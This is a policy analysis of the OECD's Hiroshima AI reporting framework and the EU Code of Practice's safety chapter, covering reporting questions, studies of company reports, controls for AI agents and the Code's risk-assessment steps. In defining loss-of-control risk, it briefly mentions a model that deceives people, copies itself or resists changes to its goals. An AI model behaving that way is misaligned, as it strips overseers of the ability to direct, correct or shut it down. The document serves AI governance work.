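# The Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework and the EU Code of Practice as International Templates for AI Risk Assessment

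## What the two instruments are and how to tell whether one has become a common method

The Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice both deal with how companies that build advanced AI models account for the models' risks. The Hiroshima framework is a questionnaire. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs it on behalf of the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies and publishes the reports of organisations that choose to take part. The Code of Practice is a set of commitments that a company can sign to show that it complies with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Two of its three chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, the Safety and Security chapter (hereafter the Code), covers the severe risks of the most advanced models.

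A Hiroshima report mostly describes an organisation's general practices, and anyone can read it. Under the Code, a company assesses one model at a time and sends the result to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. When it launched the framework, the OECD (2025) said it wanted to promote "interoperability and consistency across international AI governance mechanisms", and the experts who drafted the Code hoped that global standards could start from their text. Judging whether these hopes have been met requires knowing where each document came from and defining "common method" strictly enough that an instrument could fail to qualify.

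### From the Hiroshima summit to the reporting framework

At their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, the G7 leaders announced a working group on generative AI to address issues ranging from copyright to disinformation, according to the Manila Bulletin's *G7 calls for 'responsible' use of generative AI* (2023). In September the G7's digital ministers (2023) endorsed an OECD report on the technology's risks and opportunities. On 30 October the G7 leaders (2023) welcomed the main product of the work, a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution study of the whole process, lists among these actions identifying and mitigating risk, reporting publicly, authenticating AI-generated content and developing technical standards. Severe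 risk is therefore one of several subjects in the code, and the reporting framework kept the same breadth.

The code of conduct had no monitoring, a problem Italy took up during its G7 presidency in 2024. After a ministerial declaration at Trento in March, the G7's working group on digital affairs asked the OECD to find a way to track how organisations applied the code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it between 9 July and 6 September. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) counts 20 participating organisations from 10 countries, five of them outside the G7 (Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland). The participants included start-ups, universities and auditing firms as well as developers of advanced systems.

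The final version opened in February 2025. Thirteen companies had already pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and seven Japanese companies. The OECD promised that companies would now be able to provide "comparable information" about how they manage risk. In May 2026 it released a shorter version 2.0, designed to bring in more kinds of organisation, especially small and medium-sized enterprises (OECD, 2026). Wider participation makes comparability harder to achieve, because a form that suits both a small firm and OpenAI has to leave a lot unspecified.

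### The AI Act's duties on the most advanced models

The law behind the Code is the AI Act, which has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The Act singles out those with *systemic risk*. To meet the legal definition, a risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models and must have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. The definition excludes harms that any older or weaker model could cause just as well.

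The EU AI Act's *Article 55* places four duties on a company that provides a model with systemic risk:

- It must evaluate the model with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and this includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at the level of the Union.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
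- It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The article does not list risks, specify a test or set a score that a model must stay under. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Act "relatively vague" on how companies should carry out its requirements, and the Code exists to supply the missing detail.

Whether a model falls under these duties depends first on how much calculation went into training it. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The threshold does not measure the speed of the computers or what the finished model can do. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than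 300 years to reach it, while 10,000 such chips running at full speed would need about 12 days.

A common way to estimate a language model's training compute is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list compiled up to mid-2025 by the research group Epoch AI, gives the same figure. Many developers do not publish their parameter and token counts, so Epoch AI estimated the compute for some of their models from scores on standard tests, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The list has 33 models from 12 developers, and Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also belong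 on it.

The presumption is a rough proxy for capability. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The bigger difficulty is that the threshold is fixed while training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. In a statement at the start of the GPAI (general-purpose AI) Code of Practice's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting explained that they had written for about 5 to 15 companies. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or find other ways to limit the duties to the frontier. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*), and the text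 of the Act as of 27 July 2026 keeps the old threshold.

### Why a voluntary code carries legal weight

Codes of practice entered the AI Act late. In November 2023, a few weeks after the G7 leaders welcomed the Hiroshima code of conduct, France, Germany and Italy objected to putting untested binding rules on the largest models and suggested mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. Negotiators apparently turned that suggestion into the Act's codes of practice during the final talks, which left no public record. The AI Office then appointed 13 independent experts to write one. According to the European Commission, they went through three rounds of consultation and more than 1,600 written submissions. The Code came out on 10 July 2025.

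Signing the Code is voluntary, but every company that provides a model with systemic risk in the EU has to satisfy Article 55, and the Code is the easiest way to show that it does. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office concentrates on whether signatories keep to the Code, while other companies have to demonstrate compliance by other means and explain why those means suffice. They can do this, for instance, with a gap analysis that compares their own measures with those in the Code, so even a company that refuses to sign may end up measuring itself against the Code. Companies that don't sign may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

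CSET describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", which slightly overstates it. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, only a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the Commission has requested, gives a company that presumption. Until such a standard exists, a signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. Article 56, as amended in 2026, also no longer lets the Commission approve a code and give it general validity throughout the Union. The Code gets its force from the Act, which since August 2026 has allowed the Commission to fine providers up to 3% of turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). This applies to a company in California or Shanghai only for models it places on the EU market.

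### Templates and the Brussels effect

Beyond that market, the Code could spread only as a *de facto template*, a document that companies or lawmakers copy or follow without being obliged to. The Hiroshima framework has no law behind it anywhere, so it depends on this kind of uptake from the start. EU rules can spread by a well-known route that the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. Companies that sell worldwide often find it cheaper to meet one strict standard everywhere than to make a separate version of a product for Europe, so European rules shape what people buy in other countries.

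CSET sees a reason to expect something similar here. The Code applies to models, and training a model with more than 10^25 operations costs so much that a company is unlikely to build a separate one for each jurisdiction to escape the AI Act. But CSET also notes that a company can comply through its own framework, and that Meta had already declined to sign.

The argument also gives a reason to think only that companies will sell the same *model* everywhere, not that they will assess its risks in the same way. A company could follow the Code for its European release, file the documents in Brussels, and use a different procedure, or none, when it releases the same model elsewhere or uses it internally. Safeguards that filter a model's answers can also differ from country to country. Customers outside Europe might still benefit from tests that the company ran for the AI Office, but those tests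 would not give their governments a method for assessing risk.

The chairs of the drafting group made the best-known claim for the Code as a template. They called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and wrote that it "can be a starting point for global standards". They had just spent nine months on the text and no company had yet applied it, so this is a forecast by people with a stake in it. They also acknowledged what was missing, asking the Commission in the same statement to enlarge the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and to engage "much more actively" with other governments. Calling the chapter a starting point is also a modest claim, because two countries can start from the same chapter and write rules that produce largely unrelated results.

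### What people would have to share

A common method, in the sense that matters for international comparison, lets people in different states produce results that they can set side by side. Four things can be shared, and states may share some without the others:

- *Risk categories* are the kinds of harm that everyone looks for. The Code, for instance, has four that a signatory must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
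- *Procedure* is the sequence of steps, with rules on who takes them and when. A duty to assess a model before release, and again after adding safeguards, belongs here.
- *Measurement* covers the tests and the conditions under which people run them: which tasks they set, how hard they try to draw out the model's abilities, and whether its safeguards are on or off.
- *The threshold of acceptable risk* is the result at which a developer must add protection or hold the model back.

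Shared categories and procedures make documents look alike, but their results can be compared only if they were measured the same way. To reach the same decision about the same result, regulators also need a shared threshold.

Suppose two states adopt an identical form requiring developers to say whether their model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. In the first state, a company tests its model on 200 multiple-choice virology questions with the safeguards on. The model gets 40% right, which is below the company's own limit of 60%, so the company releases it. In the second state, another company switches the safeguards off and watches beginners plan laboratory work. Those with access to the model complete 30% more of the steps than those with only a search engine. This exceeds the company's limit of 10%, so it delays the release. Both regulators receive a completed form, but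 neither can tell which model is more dangerous, because a share of correct answers and a gain in completed steps are different quantities. Either company might have made the opposite decision if it had used the other's test.

The problem in this invented example is real. Bogen and colleagues concluded from the first 24 Hiroshima reports that the form's flexibility let very different organisations take part but also limits how far anyone can compare their answers. Under the Code, as CSET notes, each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, though it has to do so in advance. Governments have known for some time that a shared threshold is missing. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The agreement did not set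 the thresholds themselves.

### Spread, and what caused it

An instrument that passed on all four counts inside its home territory would still be a regional method. To count as international, the Code has to be in use outside the EU, and the Hiroshima framework outside the G7. Use means that a company assesses a model in the prescribed way or that a government writes the method into law or policy, not just that a minister praises it.

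There must also be evidence that the instrument caused the practices that look like its spread. This is hard to show because both instruments have related instruments that ask for similar things. Alongside the governments' agreement at Seoul, companies made their own commitments, which the UK government published as the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen firms joined at first, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported, and others followed by February 2025. The firms undertook to publish safety frameworks, to define in them the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and to hold back a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Some already had such policies, including Anthropic, which published one in September 2023, and OpenAI, which did so that December.

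All this happened before the Code existed. If a law in another country now requires developers to publish a safety framework with thresholds, the lawmakers may have taken the idea from the Code, from Seoul, or from the companies. The two instruments may also have borrowed from other schemes. The EU joined the AI Seoul Summit (2024) declaration together with Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, among others, and under Article 56 the AI Office must take "international approaches" into account when codes are drawn up. The OECD was to map existing reporting schemes before it settled the final Hiroshima questions, to avoid duplication.

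Resemblance to an instrument is therefore weak evidence of its influence unless the shared feature was new in that instrument. For example, the Code requires each signatory to estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached so far. A risk tier is a level of risk, defined in advance, that calls for particular safeguards. The Seoul commitments contained no such requirement, so finding it in a foreign statute would be fairly clear evidence that it came from the Code. A citation of the Code in a bill or its drafting record would be stronger still. For companies, the most useful evidence is a change of practice after July 2025 that also covers releases outside Europe, together with a stated reason or a comparison with similar companies that did not sign. If a company published a safety framework in 2023 and later relabelled it for the AI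 Office, that shows at most that the Code was compatible with its existing practice.

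## Reporting under the Hiroshima framework and what the reports reveal

By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports under the Hiroshima framework, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, each under the name of the organisation that filed it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and South Korea's Fayston Preparatory School have each filed twice. The reports are direct evidence of whether a shared questionnaire leads to answers that people in different countries can compare.

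### Who may report

For the first version, the OECD accepted reports only from organisations in certain jurisdictions. The jurisdiction had to meet at least one of three conditions:

- It is a member of the OECD.
- It is a member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental initiative that joined forces with the OECD in 2024.
- It adheres to the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding statement of principles from 2019 that is also open to countries outside the OECD.

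China does not appear to meet any of them, which shuts out developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, at least when they report from China. It is not among the OECD members listed in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), nor among the Partnership's 46 member countries in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. In December 2023 the OECD counted eight non-member adherents to the Recommendation: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. By June 2025 there were ten, including Saudi Arabia, according to the Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). The rules do not define when an organisation is "based" in a jurisdiction, so a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore might qualify, but no organisation from Singapore has filed a report.

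The eligibility test seems to remain in the revised framework. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a web page for organisations trying out the new form, still required them to come from an eligible jurisdiction. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the current public description, presents the framework as open to organisations "across the AI value chain" and does not mention location. So far, though, all 35 reports from 2026 come from countries that met the old conditions, mostly OECD members, plus India (through the Partnership) and Romania (through the Recommendation).

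The rule also excludes some countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process. Bogen and colleagues found 13 of them in the Hiroshima Friends Group, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Three of the 13 (Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus) belong to the EU, and the EU's own adherence to the Recommendation may or may not qualify their organisations.

### From the form to a published report

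The first version had 39 questions under seven themes. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the themes but has 31 numbered questions.

| Theme | Questions in the first version | Numbered questions in version 2.0 | What organisations describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 6 | How they define risks, test systems and learn from incidents |
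| Risk management and information security | 8 | 8 | Safeguards, data quality, privacy and security |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | 6 | What they publish about their systems' abilities and limits |
| Organisational governance and incident management | 8 | 5 | Who is responsible, staff training and incident records |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 2 | Labels and watermarks for AI-generated content |
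| Research and investment | 4 | 2 | Work on safety and on social and environmental effects |
| Human and global interests | 4 | 2 | Education and projects for the public benefit |

The fall from 39 to 31 questions is a poor guide to the effort involved, because most of the new questions have lettered follow-ups. For the pilot of version 2.0, the OECD estimated that the form takes about three to four hours to complete, depending on how easily an organisation can gather the information. That is enough time to write down existing practices but not to assess a model. Severe risk takes up only a small part of the form. Companies describe their tests for dangerous capabilities mainly under the first theme, and other parts of the form cover copyright, watermarks and digital literacy.

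Under the first version's rules, an organisation had to answer every question, attest that its answers were accurate to the best of its knowledge, and file again at least every 12 months. The OECD's staff then checked that the organisation came from an eligible jurisdiction, that no answer was missing, and that the links worked. They did not assess the substance of the answers. They could ask for supporting information that would stay private, but the rules did not specify what they would do with it. The OECD now states in a disclaimer on its site that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what companies submit.

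The OECD does not score the reports either. Organisations that commit to the Hiroshima code of conduct and complete the form appear with their names and logos on a public list under the "HAIP Brand" (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process). The OECD states that a listing neither endorses their practices nor certifies that they comply with the code. The first version's rules allowed the OECD to remove an organisation that missed the annual update, gave inaccurate information, or acted inconsistently with its report. The OECD does not compare reports with conduct, so it would probably learn of a mismatch only from someone outside, such as a journalist or a former employee.

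Publication also limits what a company can include in its report. The OECD tells organisations to leave out confidential, proprietary and otherwise sensitive information. A developer that had found a way around its own safeguards, or had measured how much its model helps with a step in making a weapon, would have good reasons not to publish the details. Even an honest report would therefore omit some of the evidence a regulator would most want to see.

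### What the risk questions leave open

To show companies what a finished report looks like, the OECD published a sample with the real questions and meaningless filler answers from an invented organisation, ExampleCompany (2025). The first question is how the organisation defines or classifies "different types of risks related to AI, such as unreasonable risks". The OECD did not define an unreasonable risk in the question or name any harm that every organisation must consider. One company can give a complete answer about the point at which a model would give too much help with biological weapons, and another can give one about the danger that a chatbot quotes the wrong price to a customer.

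The question on testing concerns a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". It gives red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, as an example of a suitable test. The form does not require a particular scenario or a minimum number of testers or hours, and it does not specify whether the safeguards should be on or off. It also does not define a result at which a system would count as unfit.

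The OECD also asked whether organisations use "quantitative and/or qualitative risk evaluation metrics", and with what caveats. The same box contained two unrelated questions, about how outsiders can report vulnerabilities and whether the organisation rewards them. A company could answer the part on metrics by writing that it uses both kinds, without naming any metric or giving a value. The remaining questions under this theme covered the practices used to find risks, incident reports, outside expertise, technical standards and cooperation with other organisations.

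The form gives organisations a common list of topics. Of the four things a common method could share, it covers part of the procedure, because every organisation has to address testing and incidents. It does not specify which risks to test for, how to measure them or how much risk is acceptable.

### What version 2.0 changed

In version 2.0, the OECD added the structured answer options and separate tracks for different kinds of organisation that first-round participants had asked for. An organisation starts by choosing one or more roles. Model developers design and train models, application developers build products or services with those models, and deployers put the products to use. Symbols next to each question show which roles the OECD recommends it for, so a bank that bought its chatbot, for example, can skip a question about the sources of training data.

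Many questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. An organisation can tick that it classifies risks using its own taxonomy, in consultation with outsiders or under an external framework, and the form gives the EU Code as one example of such a framework. It can also tick that it has extra safety measures for models that reach a dangerous level of capability, for instance in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The next question lists 17 ways of finding risks, from internal red teaming to automated monitoring, plus a box for anything else. An organisation that brings in outside red teams also states whether a national AI safety or security institute took part.

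Question 1A comes closest to a shared method. It concerns the thresholds at which an organisation would regard severe risks as "unreasonable" unless adequately mitigated. In a note, the OECD refers companies to the capability thresholds of the Seoul commitments and to thresholds based on the severity of harm. But companies set these thresholds themselves, and those without formal ones may describe their policies or decision criteria instead. Another new question covers who has the authority to approve a system's deployment, what evidence they need, and which safeguards must be in place. A regulator could learn a lot about a company's procedure from a careful answer.

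Most questions also have a field for "Tools used / Metrics used", which refers to a catalogue on the OECD's website. Companies enter the names of metrics in this field, not results. A developer could name a well-known biology test without giving its model's score or explaining how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities.

The other main addition concerns *AI agents*, systems that use tools and act with some autonomy to reach a goal. Organisations that develop or deploy agents now indicate which controls they have:

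- limits on what an agent may do, such as a list of permitted tools or a closed test environment;
- human oversight, including approval of sensitive actions and ways to interrupt the agent;
- monitoring for unusual behaviour;
- logs of the agent's actions.

Companies can also tick "Not currently implemented". Other boxes cover risks from interactions between agents, emergency controls after deployment, and whether users are told that a system is acting on their behalf. These are useful prompts for a company that has just started to use agents. But they don't specify how well a control has to work, so a company that logs an agent's actions and never reads the logs can truthfully tick the same box as one that reviews them every day.

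### What researchers found in the reports of 2025

Three teams studied the first version, and they counted different numbers of reports because more kept arriving. There were 19 at the beginning of May 2025, 20 by the end of that month, 24 by late November and 25 at the end of the year.

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025), the OECD's own analysis, identified common practices under each theme in the first 20 reports. According to the summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, organisations often relied on the OECD AI Principles and the EU AI Act to classify risks. Those with highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. The larger technology firms concentrated more on systemic risks and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Companies with consumer products published documentation on their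 models and systems, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar tools, but few organisations had adopted them.

These findings show that the biggest developers have capability thresholds in common, but not that the Hiroshima framework led to them. Some safety frameworks are older than the questionnaire, and the OECD relied only on the companies' own descriptions.

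The second study, *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants to examine why companies took part and how they understood the form. A slide presentation by the EMA Lab, University of Tokyo, lists the 11 as seven Japanese companies (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and four American ones (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). They did not include Anthropic or any European organisation.

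The companies wrote for five audiences: international bodies, policymakers, business partners, the general public and their own staff. Some wanted to show that they followed international norms or were ready for future regulation, while others wanted to tell clients clearly who is responsible for which risks. Many found preparing the report as valuable as publishing it, because departments had to agree on terms and responsibilities. But they were unsure how much detail to give, whether to describe individual models or company-wide policy, and whether to answer as developers or as deployers. *Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, the summary of the interviews on the OECD's website, adds that companies used words such as "safety" and "robustness" in different senses. Two companies could therefore give the same answer and mean different things, and readers would not be able to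 tell even if the form were improved.

Bogen and colleagues, from Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), drew on the widest evidence. They read all 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses from people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the framework's designers, as well as practitioners and civil society representatives. Japanese organisations had filed nine of the reports and American ones seven. Canada and Germany accounted for two each, while Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one apiece. Eighteen of the reporting organisations were large, three were medium-sized and three had fewer than ten employees.

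They found that the organisations differed in what they reported on. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with documentation on specific models, and one wrote mainly about a model. Eight answered primarily as developers and six as deployers, while the others mixed these perspectives or took another approach. About a third linked extensively to other web pages, which may change after publication, and some reports gave links instead of answers. Many organisations did not make clear which practices they already followed and which they were still planning or trying out.

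A report's length is not a reliable guide to its content. According to Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions, the shortest report has nine pages and the longest, Microsoft's, has 60. Anthropic's has ten and OpenAI's has 30. The second-longest, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, a Canadian company that marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

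The most important finding for comparing risks is that companies described their red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates, test scores or other figures that would show how well these worked. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which were about whether an organisation does something. They also noticed that developers under the closest public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others, despite having the staff to write detailed answers, and referred readers to documents they had already published. Those documents may well contain test results, but their disclosure can't be credited to the Hiroshima framework.

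This finding is stronger than the survey results because the team read every report available at the time. The team recruited survey participants through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers cannot represent the AI industry as a whole. About half of respondents knew of the framework but not in detail, and the share is probably lower among people with no link to AI policy. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose reports were among those the team assessed, donate to Brookings, though the study's account of what large companies disclosed is hardly flattering.

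### Who has reported since version 2.0

When it launched version 2.0, the OECD (2026) published the names of more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete the new form. By the end of November, about 20 of them had a report on the OECD's website. Those without one included Amazon, Capgemini, Mistral AI, SoftBank and Zalando. Organisations can file at any time, so these have not broken their pledge. The OECD originally encouraged organisations to report by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis, and it now accepts reports for that analysis until 15 January 2027.

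The pledge list also omits some companies that have reported. Anthropic is not on it, but filed a second report that the OECD published on 2 October 2026. Google, which reported in 2025, also appears to have filed again. NTT and Hitachi also reported without having pledged.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
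| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Sixteen of the 25 organisations that filed reports in 2025 had filed again by the end of November 2026. The other nine, including Amazon, SoftBank, Preferred Networks and the Israeli developer AI21, had gone more than a year without an update. The OECD could have removed them from the brand list for this under the first version's rules. It used softer language when it announced version 2.0, inviting organisations to update their reports annually.

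Nineteen organisations reported for the first time in 2026, ten of them French. France held the G7 presidency that year, and the OECD launched the new version in Paris at an event organised by the business group Tech7. The newcomers may have liked the simpler form, or they may have responded to encouragement from their government and industry associations. We cannot tell from the numbers alone which mattered more. Growth outside France was modest. No organisation from Italy or the United Kingdom has ever reported, although both countries belong to the G7 and Italy first took up the problem of monitoring.

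Most of the newcomers also have little to do with the risks of the most advanced models. They include the Paris transport operator RATP, the freelance marketplace Malt and the legal research company Jus Mundi. Cohere, a Canadian developer of large language models, is an exception. Neither Meta nor xAI appears on the list in either year. The framework reaches several leading American developers, but it has gained more deployers and small firms than developers of the models that the Code covers.

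### First findings from version 2.0

The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November 2026, is the first in a series of articles on the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. According to the article, combining tick boxes with free text makes it possible to see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. A week later the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* gave the first detailed results. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Their uses range from a few internal research agents to features in thousands of product releases.

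Twenty of the 26 organisations reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how they deal with agents in their risk management from design to operation. Only eight said they assess the whole system in which the model works, including the tools it can use, the data and memory it can access, and the other systems it connects to. This matters because the same model poses different risks when it can send emails or change files than when it can only answer questions. One firm that considered this has fewer than ten employees and checks each AI tool for what it "could do without human action".

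The counts are an improvement on the first round. The OECD's summary of the 2025 reports referred to "many" organisations or "a small number". With the new form, the OECD can state that six of 26 organisations with agents reported no specific way of identifying the risks, and it can repeat the count a year later. But the figure could change because more organisations adopted the practice, because different organisations reported, or because companies learned which answers look good. The OECD does not check the answers, so it cannot tell from the form alone which of these caused a change.

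### Flexibility and comparability

The dispute over the framework is about whether its flexibility is justified as a way to encourage participation. Bogen and colleagues argue that this flexibility weakens one of the main reasons to take part, because a company with strong safety practices gains little from its report if customers and regulators cannot see that it does better than its competitors. They add that flexibility can also deter organisations, especially small ones, which first have to work out what the OECD wants to know and how to present it.

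Many participants, however, fear that a stricter form would drive companies away. When researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants objected strongly that simple rankings would discourage participation and reward companies for looking good instead of being open. Salesforce, which has filed twice, defends the framework in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* as a way to reduce the fragmentation of AI governance. The worry about rankings has some merit, because a company that loses points for admitting that a test went badly will be less frank in next year's report. But as Bogen and colleagues point out, companies also have an interest in avoiding comparison, since it could expose practices that are worse than their peers'.

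The argument about participation applies much more to small firms and deployers than to OpenAI or Google. People who object to rankings can also still ask developers to report which dangerous capabilities they tested for, under what conditions, and with what results. The OECD could publish this information without grading anyone.

Version 2.0 addresses part of the criticism. The OECD followed the advice to mix structured and open questions and to distinguish between roles, and readers can now quickly see whether two developers both use outside red teams. It added neither the quantitative measurements that Bogen and colleagues had suggested nor a place to state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked. In *Inside AI risk management*, the OECD says the new version makes it easier to compare "reported practices", which is accurate, because developers who tick the same boxes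 may still have run very different tests.

The separate routes would allow the OECD to ask the few organisations that train the most advanced models for test conditions and results. The questions for everyone else could stay the same, so schools and start-ups would not be driven away. Developers might refuse, since the framework is voluntary, or give only results they had already published. So far the OECD has used the routes to spare organisations irrelevant questions, and has not asked the largest developers for the measurements needed for a comparison.

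## Assessing systemic risk under the EU Code, step by step

Companies that sign the Code have to tell the AI Office much of what the Hiroshima form leaves out, including how they tested a particular model and the results. The Safety and Security chapter of the GPAI Code of Practice has ten commitments, divided into more specific measures, and four appendices. Most of the commitments form a cycle in which a developer writes down its rules, looks for risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must complete the cycle before it puts a model on the EU market, and repeat it whenever a change or an incident seriously undermines its earlier conclusions.

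Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Companies want to use it to protect their networks, but criminals could use it to break into them.

### Writing the safety framework

Under Measure 1.1, the developer first writes a *Safety and Security Framework*, its standing document on how it manages severe risks. The framework must contain:

- the points, such as a certain amount of training, at which the developer will run quick tests between full assessments;
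- the risk tiers and other acceptance criteria by which it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, with its reasons for choosing them;
- an outline of the safeguards that each tier calls for;
- a forecast of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached;
- an account of whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead with a model, and how;
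- the division of responsibility for managing risk;
- the procedure for updating the framework.

In the example, the developer sets a tier for models that can break into at least 10 of 20 simulated company networks without human help. Its best earlier model broke into four. It forecasts a 60% chance of having a model in the new tier within a year. The Code allows this kind of estimate, or a range of dates, as long as the developer explains its assumptions and uncertainties. Developers may also consider forecasts they have made jointly. No measure sets a standard of accuracy or a penalty for being wrong, but the AI Office can compare the forecasts with what happens. If a developer expected to reach a tier in three years and reached it in eight months, its other forecasts are probably wrong too.

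The developer must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. At least once a year after that, the developer must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether it has followed its own rules, and record any failures to follow them. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a template based mainly on the Code, with example wording and blank sections for developers to fill in. Templates like this save work, but they also make it easy to write a framework that covers every heading without making any decisions specific to the company's models.

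Commitment 8 covers responsibility for systemic risk. Companies must assign people to oversee risk management, manage the risks, support and monitor that work, and assure the board that it is adequate. The Code accepts as sufficient an arrangement in which the executive who monitors risk management does not also run research or product development, but companies may organise themselves differently. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives them a detailed checklist, because the measure on allocating responsibilities was the part of the commitment that most needed clarifying. A company's framework will show a conflict of interest if the person who has to meet the launch date also confirms that the model is safe to launch.

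### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess four risks, which Appendix 1.4 defines roughly as follows:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks*: the model helps to cause attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier for beginners to build or more destructive in the hands of experts.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model. This might happen because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
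- *Cyber offence*: the model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks possible, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model makes it possible to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to individuals.

A developer cannot drop any of these risks, even one it considers remote. No company's framework comprehensively addressed all four when the Code came out, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary by someone who had given feedback on the drafts. Meta's, for example, left out loss of control. The drafters took international approaches into account when they chose the four, so finding the same categories in a foreign law is only weak evidence that the Code influenced it.

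The developer must also look for other systemic risks, starting from the five broad types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must consider examples ranging from major accidents and discrimination to concentration of power and animal welfare. It then examines the nature and sources of each possible risk and decides which are systemic. Sources include the model's capabilities, its *propensities* (how it tends to behave, such as making up facts) and its *affordances* (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as using tools).

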